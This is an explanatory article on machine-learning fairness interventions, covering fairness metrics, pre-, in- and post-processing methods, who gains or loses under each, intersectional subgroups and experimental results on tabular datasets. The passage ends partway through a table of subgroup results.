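# Whether fairness interventions reduce bias equally across demographic groups, and whether the groups they help overlap

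## How fairness interventions work and how their effects are measured

A fairness intervention, which many papers call a bias mitigation method, changes a predictive model's data, training or outputs in order to reduce differences between demographic groups. Most of the research concerns models that sort people into two classes, such as approve and refuse, using recorded facts like income, age and occupation. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found 341 publications on making them fairer.

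For example, a lender might use a model trained on earlier customers' records to score each loan applicant. The score estimates the applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender approves everyone above a cutoff. An audit finds that the model approves men far more often than women, so the lender replaces it with one that approves both at the same rate.

The equal rates may have come about because more women get loans or because fewer men do, so they don't show whether each group gained. They also don't show who gained within a group. The new approvals may have gone to women who had narrowly missed the cutoff, mostly to married women, or to women with long credit histories. Another method with the same fairness score might have changed the decisions for quite different people.

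Deleting sex from the records would not have solved the problem. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification* that many features are each weakly correlated with group membership, and a model can combine them to predict it accurately. Fairness interventions therefore act directly on the difference between groups, which requires data on group membership.

### Rates and gaps

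To measure fairness, researchers group people by a protected attribute, A, which in the lender's case is sex. The lender's existing model is the baseline model, f, trained only to predict well. For an applicant with record x, f(x) = 1 means approval and f(x) = 0 means refusal. Y = 1 means the applicant is qualified, here that they would repay, and Y = 0 means they are unqualified. The baseline model favours men, so men are the advantaged group and women the disadvantaged group. Papers often call these groups privileged and unprivileged.

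Three rates describe what happens to a group a. The vertical bar means "among".

- Selection rate, the share of the group that the model approves: P(f(X) = 1 | A = a)
- True positive rate, the share of its qualified members that the model approves: P(f(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = 1)
- False positive rate, the share of its unqualified members that the model approves: P(f(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = 0)

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, requires only equal true positive rates. In credit research, the meanings of false positive and false negative are often swapped because many lenders label default as the "positive" outcome.

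Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever the groups repay at different rates, while equalized odds always allows one.

The table shows an invented lender with 100 male applicants, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 female applicants, of whom 40 would. Either of two models could replace the baseline, a stricter one that approves fewer men or a looser one that approves more women.

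| | Baseline model | Stricter model | Looser model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, men | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Selection rate, women | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| True positive rate, men | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| True positive rate, women | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate, men | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate, women | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Selection gap (men minus women) | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
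| True positive gap (men minus women) | 10 points | −10 points | −10 points |
| False positive gap (men minus women) | 10 points | −10 points | −10 points |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 152 | 148 | 148 |

The two candidate models have identical gaps and make the same number of correct decisions. But under the stricter model, 20 fewer men get loans and the number of women who do is unchanged, while under the looser model, 20 more women get loans and the number of men is unchanged. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example of the same contrast. Its two fairer models have identical accuracy and fairness scores, but one refuses a man whom the old model accepted, and the other accepts a woman whom the old model refused.

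A difference between two groups' rates shows how far apart the rates are but not how high they are, so it is zero whether both groups are at 40% or both are at 60%. Ratios have the same limitation. The lender's baseline has a selection ratio of 40/60, or 67%, which falls short of the "80 percent rule" cited in American debates about discrimination law. Both candidates reach 100%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, report the criticism that such measures are "strictly egalitarian", since scores improve even with levelling down, which narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the worse-off one. To tell whether a group gained, one has to compare that group's own rates before and after the intervention.

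Even a higher selection rate does not always mean that a group has gained. Of the 20 extra women the looser model approves, 12 would default. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, point out that a borrower who cannot repay ends up in debt and finds later credit harder to get, which can be worse than being refused the loan.

Published gap measures also differ in whether they keep the sign. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one group's rate from the other's and keeps the sign. Many other papers take the absolute value. One common measure, the average odds difference, averages the true positive and false positive gaps and then takes the absolute value. It is 10 points for all three models in the table, although the baseline favours men and both candidates favour women. Because this measure averages the gaps before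 dropping the sign, a true positive gap of 10 points and a false positive gap of −10 points would cancel to zero, a perfect score. Krco and colleagues avoid this by adding the absolute values of the two gaps.

When a study considers two or more protected attributes, it can combine them into intersectional subgroups. For example, sex and race, with two categories each, give four subgroups. Chen and colleagues then measure the largest gap between any two subgroups, so the subgroups between those two extremes do not affect the result.

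### Three places to intervene

Researchers sort fairness interventions by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model is trained, and post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model. Hort and colleagues counted 123 publications that used pre-processing, 212 that used in-processing and 56 that used post-processing. Some publications combined them.

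The best-known pre-processing method is reweighing, also spelled reweighting. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, explain it with ten job applicants. Four of the five men got the job and two of the five women did, so the hiring rates are 80% and 40%. Each record receives a weight, which is the frequency its combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the frequency it actually has:

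weight(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Half the applicants are women and six in ten applicants got the job, so if hiring were independent of gender, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. By the same calculation, each refused woman gets 0.67, each hired man 0.75 and the one refused man 2. In the weighted data, the hired women count as three people and the refused women as two, so the women's hiring rate is 60%. The men's figures are the same. A standard learning algorithm then trains on the weighted records.

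The weights keep the overall hiring rate in the training data at six in ten, so the women's rate rises by 20 points and the men's falls by 20. The correction also relies heavily on rare cases. Each refused man now counts double, and so does anything unusual in his record. Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal rates in the model's later decisions, though Kamiran and Calders expect those later rates to be closer.

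They also describe massaging, which edits the outcomes in the records. With the same ten applicants, massaging uses a ranking model's scores to change the highest-scoring refused woman to hired and the lowest-scoring hired man to refused. Both groups then have a hiring rate of 60%, as they did after reweighing, but massaging changes only two records, while reweighing adjusted the weights of all ten.

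In-processing methods work on the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The simplest add a penalty for unfairness. In the general formula of *Counterfactual fairness* (2020), the total is (1 − λ) × loss + λ × penalty, and a larger λ gives fairness more weight. Kozodoi and colleagues describe one such method for lenders, the prejudice remover. Its penalty is the mutual information between decision and group, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other:

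PI = Σ P(ŷ, a) × ln [ P(ŷ, a) / (P(ŷ) × P(a)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of predicted decision ŷ and group a. PI is about 0.02 for the hypothetical lender's baseline and exactly zero for both the stricter and the looser model. If the loss were the number of errors, these two models would have the same value on the whole formula, and some incidental detail of the training would determine which one it produced.

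Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed penalty with a second model. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), a predictor scores the applicants, and an adversary learns to predict the protected attribute from that score. The adversary receives only the score when the goal is demographic parity. For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome, so the score improves its predictions only by adding information about group membership that the outcome doesn't provide.

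Each training step starts with the change to the predictor's weights that would improve its predictions. The update removes any component of that change along the adversary's gradient, so that improving the predictor does not also help the adversary, and then adds a term that makes the adversary's guesses worse. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example with a group marker r and a feature u that is correlated with it. Ordinary training gives each a weight of about 0.7. Adversarial training gives u a weight of 0.6 and r a weight of −0.6, so the predictor subtracts from u the part that reflects group membership.

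Post-processing keeps the trained model and its scores but sets a separate cutoff for each group. The lender can match the approval rates of the stricter model by raising the men's cutoff until 40 pass, or those of the looser model by lowering the women's cutoff until 60 pass. Approving 50 of each would also satisfy demographic parity. The lender chooses the shared approval rate directly, whereas with a penalty it is determined during training.

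Equalized odds is harder to reach with cutoffs because both the true and false positive rates have to match across groups. As a group's cutoff moves, its two rates trace a curve, and the curves for men and women may not meet at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising. A group can have two cutoffs, say 0.5 and 0.7. The lender refuses everyone below the lower cutoff and approves everyone above the upper one. It decides the cases in between by a weighted coin toss, so two women with the same score can get different decisions.

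The families differ in what they require of the lender. To use separate cutoffs, the lender must know each applicant's sex when it decides. Reweighing and the penalty need that information only during training. Kamiran and Calders prefer this, partly because a lender may be legally accountable for decisions that use an applicant's sex. In-processing, however, requires full access to the training process, and Kozodoi and colleagues note that a changed credit model may need a regulator's approval. Post-processing requires little more than the model's scores.

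### Counting the people whose decisions change

Group rates are net figures. If 20 more women get loans, perhaps 20 women gained and none lost, or perhaps 35 gained and 15 lost. To find out, an analyst runs the baseline model f and the new model g on the same applicants and compares the answers person by person. The people for whom the two differ form the changed set, which Krco and colleagues write as

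Δ(g) = { x : f(x) ≠ g(x) }

The size of this set divided by the number of applicants gives the share of applicants the switch affects. A person gains a favourable decision if g(x) > f(x) and loses one if g(x) < f(x). Researchers can then count how many men and women gained and how many lost favourable decisions, and use their other characteristics to see which part of each group they came from.

To compare two interventions, g and h, the analyst takes the overlap of their changed sets, also called intersection over union:

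overlap = |Δ(g) ∩ Δ(h)| / |Δ(g) ∪ Δ(h)|

Suppose one method changes the decisions for people A, B, C and D, and another changes them for C, D, E and F. Both methods change the decisions for two people, C and D, and at least one method changes them for six, so the overlap is 2/6, or 33%. An overlap of 100% means the methods affect exactly the same people, and zero means they affect nobody in common. If the stricter and the looser model each change only 20 decisions, their overlap is zero.

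The overlap can be much lower or higher even when the fairness scores are the same. Two versions of the looser model could each match its column in the table and add 20 women without dropping anyone. The baseline refused 12 qualified women, and each version approves 8 of them, so the two must share at least 4. It also refused 48 unqualified women, and each version approves 12 of them, so the two may share none. The overlap could therefore be as low as 11% (4 of the 36 women added by at least one version) or as high as 100%.

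When there are only two possible decisions, anyone whose decision is changed by both methods gets the same new decision from both. The new models give different decisions for exactly the people whose decision was changed by only one method. This holds only if both methods are compared with the same baseline model.

An overlap figure depends on more than whom the methods favour. Unequal set sizes lower it. If one method changes the decisions for A and B, and another changes those two plus eight more, the overlap is only 20%, even though the larger set contains the whole smaller one. Adding methods can lower the overlap but never raise it, because the numerator counts only people who appear in every set. If a third method changes the decisions for D, E, G and H, only D is common to all three, and the overlap in the lettered example drops from 33% to 1/8, or 12.5%. Chance also affects the figure.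 Several models can score equally well overall and still decide differently about individuals (predictive multiplicity), so even one method, trained twice from different random starting points, may change the decisions for different people.

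## What theory says about who gains from a fairness target

Demographic parity requires two groups to have the same selection rate but does not specify what that rate should be. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a college course, and the baseline model accepts 27 of the men (45%) and 8 of the women (20%). The college can reach parity by cutting the men's rate to 20%, raising the women's rate to 45%, or moving both to the same rate in between.

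| | Baseline | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted, of 60 | 27 (45%) | 12 (20%) | 27 (45%) | 21 (35%) |
| Women accepted, of 40 | 8 (20%) | 8 (20%) | 18 (45%) | 14 (35%) |
| Places filled | 35 | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Men who lose a place | | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Women who gain a place | | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Under Route A, 15 men lose their places and no woman gains one, which is known as levelling down. Under Route B, ten women gain places and nobody loses one, but the college has to find ten more places. Route C keeps the original 35 places, so six women gain places and six men lose theirs.

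If the college accepts men and women at the same rate r, between 20% and 45%, then 60 × (0.45 − r) men lose a place and 40 × (r − 0.20) women gain one. Below 20%, women lose places too. At 10%, the college accepts six men and four women. That is half as many women as before, and the parity gap is still zero.

A minimum rate would rule out such results. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) formalises levelling up as the requirement that M(A = a) > t for every group a, where M is a measure such as the selection rate and t is the minimum. With a minimum of 30%, Route A fails and the other two pass. The minimum doesn't require equality, so the college could also accept 27 men and 14 women. It also doesn't protect the six men who lose their places under Route C.

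### Low overlap without randomness

The three routes also change the decisions for different people. The men are numbered from 1 to 60 and the women from 1 to 40, starting with the highest baseline score. If each route keeps this order within each sex, Route A drops men 13 to 27, Route B adds women 9 to 18, and Route C drops men 22 to 27 and adds women 9 to 14.

Routes A and B affect none of the same people, so their overlap is 0%. Routes A and C share six men out of the 21 people affected by at least one of them, an overlap of 29%. Routes B and C share six women out of 16 people, or 37.5%. All three routes achieve perfect demographic parity, use the same ranking and involve no randomness, so a low overlap alone does not show that the methods are arbitrary.

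In this example the overlap depends only on the shared rates. For two rates r and s between 20% and 45%, with r the lower one,

overlap = [60 × (0.45 − s) + 40 × (r − 0.20)] / [60 × (0.45 − r) + 40 × (s − 0.20)]

Even rates as close as 30% and 35% give an overlap of only 67%.

### When a separate cutoff for each group is enough

A method preserves order within a group if it never accepts one member while refusing another with a higher baseline score. If such a method accepts k members of a group, they are the k with the highest scores. Ties aside, two order-preserving methods that each accept 21 men and 14 women therefore accept the same 35 people, even if one reweighs the training data and the other moves cutoffs. If two methods have the same selection rate in each group but accept different people, at least one of them has changed the order within a group.

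Separate cutoffs for men and women preserve the order. Whether the college needs anything more depends on whether the baseline ranks people correctly within each sex, as Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, prove. They give each applicant two numbers. The fair probability p is the applicant's chance of the favourable outcome in an imagined world without bias. The score S is what the best possible model would learn from the biased records. A rule is optimal if no other rule improves its true positive rate or its false positive rate without worsening the other. Group-specific cutoffs on S can reproduce every rule that is optimal for p if and only if, for almost any two members x and x′ of the same group,

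p(x) ≤ p(x′) implies S(x) ≤ S(x′)

Suppose x′ has a higher fair probability p than x but a lower score S. A cutoff on p between their two probabilities accepts x′ and refuses x. No cutoff on S can do this, because any cutoff low enough to accept x′ also accepts x. If no such pair exists, S never falls as p rises, so each cutoff on p corresponds to a cutoff on S.

Goethals and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with a model that predicts high incomes. In the fair world, men and women with the same education have the same chance of a high income, but the model gives women 90% of the score it gives men with the same education. A cutoff of 0.5 for everyone therefore selects men whose fair probability is at least 0.5, but women only if theirs is at least about 0.56. Lowering the women's cutoff to 0.45 removes this difference without changing how the women rank relative to each other.

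Now suppose the bias affects only mothers. A mother with a fair probability of 0.60 gets a score of 0.50, while a woman without children has a fair probability and a score of 0.55. A cutoff of 0.58 on the fair probability would accept only the mother. A cutoff of 0.50 on the score accepts both women, and a cutoff of 0.52 accepts only the one without children. No cutoff on the score accepts only the mother, so the college would have to reorder the women.

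Members of the advantaged group can also suffer from such bias. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, imagine a CV-screening model that favours men. It may rank a man who writes about himself in the third person above one who writes in the first person, because "he" reveals the applicant's sex. Moving up the man who wrote in the first person would then correct a bias between two men.

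Nobody observes p, so a college cannot check the theorem's condition in its own records and must assume how the bias arose. The theorem also assumes that S differs from p only because the data are biased. A real model trained on limited data misorders people through ordinary error too, and an intervention might happen to improve its ranking.

Where bias within groups is unlikely, Goethals and colleagues recommend a pre-processing or in-processing method only if it ranks the members of each group more accurately. Otherwise they would keep the baseline's ranking and set a separate cutoff for each group. All the pre-processing and in-processing methods they tested reordered people within groups.

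With separate cutoffs, the college may treat two otherwise identical people differently because of their sex, which some laws forbid. But leaving out a protected attribute such as sex can reduce accuracy. In the simulations of *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), as the limit on unfairness tightened, the error rate rose sharply for a classifier that could not use group membership but stayed fairly stable for one that could.

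### What "optimal" means here

Separate cutoffs are also arguably the most accurate way to reach parity. Suppose a rule accepts the woman in 15th place and refuses the one in 14th. Accepting the woman in 14th place instead leaves the women's selection rate unchanged and raises the expected number of students who pass. The proof in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) uses improvements of this kind to construct, from any other rule that meets the target, a cutoff rule that also meets it and has a higher payoff.

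*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the result to partial fairness and to many other measures. The analysis covers all possible decision rules, so it applies whether a rule comes from pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing. In one example, an in-processing method produced group-specific cutoffs without access to the protected attribute, because other features can stand in for it.

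Wilms and Heitz conclude that very different methods will tend towards the same decisions if they are all designed to find the best combination of payoff and fairness. The college's best shared rate depends on how much it gains from a student who passes and loses from one who fails. So two colleges with the same applicants and ranking could be right to choose different routes.

Favier and Calders call such optimality claims "tautological". In the proofs, the best rule is the one that best fits the biased data, so they already assume that the data rank people correctly within each group. If the records undervalue the woman ranked 15th, accepting her ahead of the one ranked 14th may be fairer and, in the world without bias, more accurate.

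### Equalized odds and the group predicted least well

Equalized odds can require changing the ranking even when the baseline ranks everyone correctly. Suppose half the men and half the women are qualified, meaning they would pass the course. The baseline selects 27 men, including 24 of the 30 who are qualified, and 8 women, including 6 of the 20 who are qualified. The true positive rate is 80% for men and 30% for women, while the false positive rate is 10% for both. The score distinguishes qualified from unqualified people much better among men than among women.

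A group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows how its false positive rate (horizontal axis) and true positive rate (vertical axis) change as its cutoff moves. A perfect score would reach the top left corner, and random guessing stays on the diagonal. By using a weighted coin toss to choose between cutoffs, the college can also reach points between a group's curve and the diagonal, but never points above the curve.

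Equalized odds puts both groups at the same point on the graph, so both must be able to reach it. At each false positive rate, the best point both can reach is on the lower of the two curves, which in this example is always the women's. The table compares an equalized odds rule with Route C, carried out using separate cutoffs. Both fill the same 35 places.

| | Route C with cutoffs | Equalized odds |
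|---|---|---|
| Qualified men accepted, of 30 | 20 (67%) | 15 (50%) |
| Unqualified men accepted, of 30 | 1 (3%) | 6 (20%) |
| Qualified women accepted, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| Unqualified women accepted, of 20 | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) |

To get the right-hand column, the college could lower the men's cutoff until 42 pass, including all 30 qualified men, and then toss a fair coin to decide whether to admit each of the 42. On average, 15 qualified and 6 unqualified men get in. That is still 21 men, but five fewer are qualified than before and five more are unqualified. The decisions about women don't change. The selection rates don't show the difference, because they are 35% for each sex in both columns.

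Hardt and colleagues measured the cost to a lender using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with borrowers in four racial groups. The scores were most accurate for white borrowers. If loans were profitable at a repayment rate of 82% or more, equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalized odds kept 80.2%, and demographic parity kept 69.8%. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates across groups, so the lender can use a single cutoff for each group, without randomizing any decisions.

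Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this cost, because a lender that loses money by predicting one group badly has a reason to collect better data about that group. But they also report that equalized odds made lending more cautious, so creditworthy people in all four groups found loans slightly harder to get. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, uses the same geometry to explain why equalized odds lowered accuracy across the whole population in tests on American census data.

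The coin toss for men works only if the college knows who is a man. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an extreme example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a test is perfectly accurate for one group but wrong about a share e of the other, and the decision depends only on the test result. A good result leads to acceptance with probability g, and a bad one with probability b. Qualified members of the first group get in with probability g, and those of the second with probability (1 − e) × g + e × b. Equalized odds requires these probabilities to be equal, which happens only if g = b, so any rule that satisfies it must ignore the test, however small e is.

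### When the target favours weaker candidates

Precision is the share of accepted people who are qualified. In the college's baseline choices, precision is 24/27 (89%) for men and 6/8 (75%) for women. To equalise precision, the college could raise the women's cutoff and accept fewer women, or lower the men's cutoff and accept more men. Either change would widen the gap in selection rates. Targeting equal precision could therefore help the group that the baseline already favours.

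The college could also choose which men to add. Suppose it lowers the men's cutoff until 40 pass, including all 30 qualified men. Precision for men is then 75%, the same as for women. But the college could also reach 75% by keeping its original 27 men, 24 of whom are qualified, and adding the five most certain to fail, since 24/32 is 75%. Only the first method gives places to more qualified men, adding six.

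In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) call the second method cherry-picking, in which the model accepts a weaker candidate and rejects a stronger one from the same group. They prove that an honest search for the best model can lead to cherry-picking, though critics usually present it as a trick for passing a fairness test. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, there is always an optimal model that does not cherry-pick, but for precision and similar performance measures, every optimal model cherry-picks under some combinations of groups and accuracy measures. The proof constructs such cases but does not show how common they are.

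Suppose 48 of the 60 men were qualified. Accepting all 60 would give a precision of 80%, and a higher cutoff would only raise it, so no ordinary cutoff could bring the men down to the women's 75%. To meet a precision target of 75%, the college would have to turn away strong men and keep weak ones. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) finds that the optimal rule under equal precision can be an upper cutoff, which accepts people below a certain probability of success and refuses those above it.

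Wilms and Heitz show that upper cutoffs can also be optimal when fairness depends on how much a decision helps or harms the person concerned, as it might for borrowers who default. A more realistic measure of benefit can thus lead to rejecting the people with the highest probabilities. When fairness depends only on selection rates, they find that the optimal rules always accept those people.

### Subgroups that single attributes can hide

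The discussion so far has treated women as one group, which can hide differences in how a classifier treats subgroups of women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a population is split evenly and independently by sex and by race (black or white), and a classifier accepts all black men, all white women and nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it satisfies demographic parity for both attributes, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. If half of each subgroup is qualified, the classifier also satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute.

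The same thing can happen under Route C. Suppose 24 of the men and 16 of the women are black, and everyone else is white. If the college accepts 14 of the 40 black applicants and 21 of the 60 white ones, both races have a selection rate of 35%, as both sexes do. These totals don't determine how many black women get in. If k black women do, so do 14 − k black men, 14 − k white women and 7 + k white men. Both parity targets are met for every k from 0 to 14, but selecting all four subgroups at the same rate would put k between 5 and 6.

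Suppose k is zero and the baseline accepted no black women either. Then black women have gained nothing from the rise in the women's selection rate from 20% to 35%. Separate cutoffs for men and women could easily produce this result. They don't change the order among women, so if the score undervalues black women, the new places go to white women first. In the ordering theorem's terms, the baseline then ranks people wrongly within the group "women". It may still rank them correctly within each of the four subgroups, in which case four cutoffs would be enough.

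Kearns and colleagues found similar subgroup violations when they applied standard learning methods to real datasets. Their remedy is to limit the following quantity for every subgroup:

share of the population in the subgroup × |overall selection rate − subgroup's selection rate|

For the black women in Route C, this is 0.16 × 0.35 = 0.056. Weighting by size stops unreliable figures for tiny subgroups from dominating the result, but it also protects those subgroups less. A subgroup that made up 2% of the applicants and received no places would score 0.007 and pass under a limit of 0.01.

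No imperfect model can treat every conceivable subgroup equally, because the qualified people it rejected are a subgroup with a selection rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups defined by protected attributes. There can still be many of these, since ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 full combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the largest violation is computationally hard in the worst case, although standard learning algorithms may find it on a particular dataset.

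In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues search for the worst-treated subgroup, add a constraint to protect it and retrain, repeating this until no subgroup exceeds the limit. This often takes fewer than ten constraints. They reject the simpler method of treating every combination of traits as a separate group from the start, because many combinations would have too few members. The college, for example, has only 16 black women among its applicants, so accepting one more raises their selection rate by six points.

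## Experiments that track gains and losses for each group

The college could reach parity with fewer men, more women, or some of each. Experiments can show which of these approaches common interventions take. Chen and colleagues tested eight such interventions on tabular data (records with one row per person and columns such as age and occupation).

The three most widely used of the eight are reweighing, adversarial debiasing, and equalized odds processing, which adjusts a trained model's decisions as Hardt and colleagues proposed. The other five come from recent software engineering research. FairSMOTE adds synthetic records to even out groups and outcomes in the training data, and removes labels that look biased. LTDD removes the biased part of each feature. MAAT trains one model for accuracy and another for fairness, then combines their predictions. FairMask replaces a person's protected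 attribute with a guess based on their other features when making a decision. MirrorFair trains models on the original records and on counterfactual versions of them, then combines the results.

Chen and colleagues used five datasets: Adult, with 45,222 people whose income the model predicts; Compas, with 6,167 criminal defendants who may reoffend; German, with 1,000 borrowers; Bank, with 30,488 bank customers who may take out a deposit; and Mep, with 15,830 people with differing healthcare needs. Taking one protected attribute at a time gives eight prediction problems, and taking two at a time gives three more. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on each problem, for a total of 44 tasks, 32 with one protected attribute and 12 with two.

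They ran each intervention 20 times per task, each time training on a new random 70% of the records and testing on the rest. They counted a group's rate as changed only if a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two sets of values by rank, found a significant difference (p < 0.05) between runs with and without the intervention. Ordinary variation between runs should therefore rarely be mistaken for an effect.

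Testing eight interventions on each of 32 single-attribute tasks gave 256 cases. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose in 164 of them (64.1%) and fell in 8 (3.1%). The advantaged group's rate fell in 133 (52.0%) and rose in 19 (7.4%). The remaining changes for each group were not significant. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 32, for each intervention.

| Intervention | Disadvantaged group's rate rose | Disadvantaged group's rate fell | Advantaged group's rate fell | Advantaged group's rate rose |
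|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorFair | 28 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| FairSMOTE | 24 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Equalized odds processing | 22 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Reweighing | 21 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| MAAT | 21 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| LTDD | 17 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 16 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| FairMask | 15 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The eight falls for disadvantaged groups are only slightly more than chance would produce. At this threshold, an intervention with no effect would show a significant fall in about 2.5% of cases, or about six of the 256. But four of the eight come from adversarial debiasing, which was also among the interventions least likely to help.

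True positive rates followed the same pattern, rising for disadvantaged groups in 55.5% of cases and falling for advantaged groups in 50.8%. The interventions therefore also changed how often qualified people received positive predictions.

Chen and colleagues also report a "large" increase in disadvantaged groups' selection rates in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, depending on the intervention. They measure effect size with Cliff's delta, which captures how consistently runs with an intervention score higher than runs without it. A shift of one percentage point can therefore count as large if the runs barely vary. FairMask, for instance, raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate by only 1.4 points on average. Some changes in individual tasks were much larger. FairSMOTE raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate from 60.6% to 85.6% in one task and cut the advantaged group's true positive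 rate from 53.9% to 18.2% in another.

### Whether one group's gain is the other's loss

The pattern that Chen and colleagues call "zero-sum" is not strictly zero-sum, because in their averages across the 32 tasks, one group's loss of favourable decisions, in percentage points, does not equal the other group's gain.

| Average change | Adversarial debiasing | Reweighing | Equalized odds processing | FairSMOTE |
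|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, advantaged | −2.6 | −4.3 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Selection rate, disadvantaged | +0.6 | +3.6 | +4.4 | +4.9 |
| True positive rate, advantaged | −4.9 | −5.8 | −4.3 | −3.5 |
| True positive rate, disadvantaged | +4.3 | +5.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 |
| False positive rate, advantaged | 0.0 | −4.3 | −1.1 | −3.5 |
| False positive rate, disadvantaged | +0.6 | +3.8 | +5.7 | +5.0 |

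If each group had 1,000 members, adversarial debiasing would result in 26 fewer favourable decisions for the advantaged group and 6 more for the disadvantaged group. With equalized odds processing, the advantaged group would receive 24 fewer and the disadvantaged group 44 more. Reweighing comes closest to balancing one group's losses with the other's gains, as expected, since its weights don't change the overall rate of favourable outcomes in the training data. MirrorFair raised the selection rate of the whole population by 2.3 percentage points on average.

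The counts also treat each group separately, so they don't show how often the disadvantaged group gained in the same case where the advantaged group lost. With reweighing, the disadvantaged group gained in 21 of 32 tasks and the advantaged group lost in 22, so both happened together in at least 11 tasks and at most 21. Across all eight interventions, the minimums add up to 49 of the 256 cases (19%) and the maximums to 132 (52%).

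By the same arithmetic, the disadvantaged group gained with no significant loss to the advantaged group in at least 32 cases, at least 13 of which involved MirrorFair. Levelling down, in which the advantaged group loses and the disadvantaged group does not significantly gain, could have occurred in as many as 84 cases. Chen and colleagues report that they did not observe the levelling-down effect found in image and text models. That is true of the overall tendency, but the counts can't rule out the effect in up to a third of the individual cases.

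The evidence also includes rank correlations, which show that the more an intervention improved the fairness score, the more the advantaged group's rates tended to fall and the disadvantaged group's to rise. This is true almost by definition, because the score is the gap between two rates. As long as the same group stays ahead, the gap can shrink only if the higher rate falls relative to the lower one.

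"Redistribution, often with some growth" would be a more accurate label than "zero-sum". The difference matters when the number of places is fixed. A college with 35 places can't let the total rise by two or three points, so it would have to raise its cutoffs again, and the experiment doesn't measure who would then lose out.

### When a wrong approval counts as a gain

False positive rates rose for disadvantaged groups in 60.9% of cases. Chen and colleagues argue that this increase, which would normally count against a model, can be read as a benefit here because the positive label is the favourable outcome, and an unqualified person who receives it still gains.

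How far that holds depends on the decision. A borrower who can't repay may be worse off with the loan, as Kozodoi and colleagues pointed out. If the Compas model wrongly predicts that a defendant won't reoffend, the defendant may well benefit, but the victim of the later offence is harmed. In the Bank data, the favourable outcome is a prediction that the customer will take out a deposit, which is likely to lead only to a sales call. In the Adult data, no decision follows, because the model only predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000.

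Interventions with similar effects on selection rates can differ a lot in who receives the extra approvals. Equalized odds processing raised the disadvantaged group's false positive rate by 5.7 points and its true positive rate by 2.5, so if half the group is qualified, more than two thirds of the extra approvals went to unqualified people. This is consistent with the method's goal of equalizing false positive rates between groups, which averaged 33.4% for advantaged groups and 22.9% for disadvantaged groups in the baseline models. FairSMOTE raised the selection rate by about as much, but raised the true positive rate by 8.1 points. Lenders and most borrowers would much prefer FairSMOTE's result.

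Extra false positives may be acceptable in medical screening. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* recommends adjusting a model for a subgroup whose cancers it misses, even though more healthy people in that subgroup will be referred. The adjustment suits settings where follow-up carries little risk, the possible benefit is high, and a person checks the referral. In bowel cancer screening, for example, a specialist nurse assesses whether someone is fit for a colonoscopy before it goes ahead. The same model may need different adjustments in hospital trusts with different guidelines.

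### Four subgroups

For the 12 tasks with two protected attributes, Chen and colleagues ranked the four intersectional subgroups by how often their members had the favourable outcome in the training data. LTDD can't handle two attributes at once, which left seven interventions and 84 cases.

| Subgroup | Selection rate rose | Selection rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 15 (18%) | 41 (49%) |
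| Ranked second | 23 (27%) | 25 (30%) |
| Ranked third | 38 (45%) | 12 (14%) |
| Ranked fourth | 57 (68%) | 4 (5%) |

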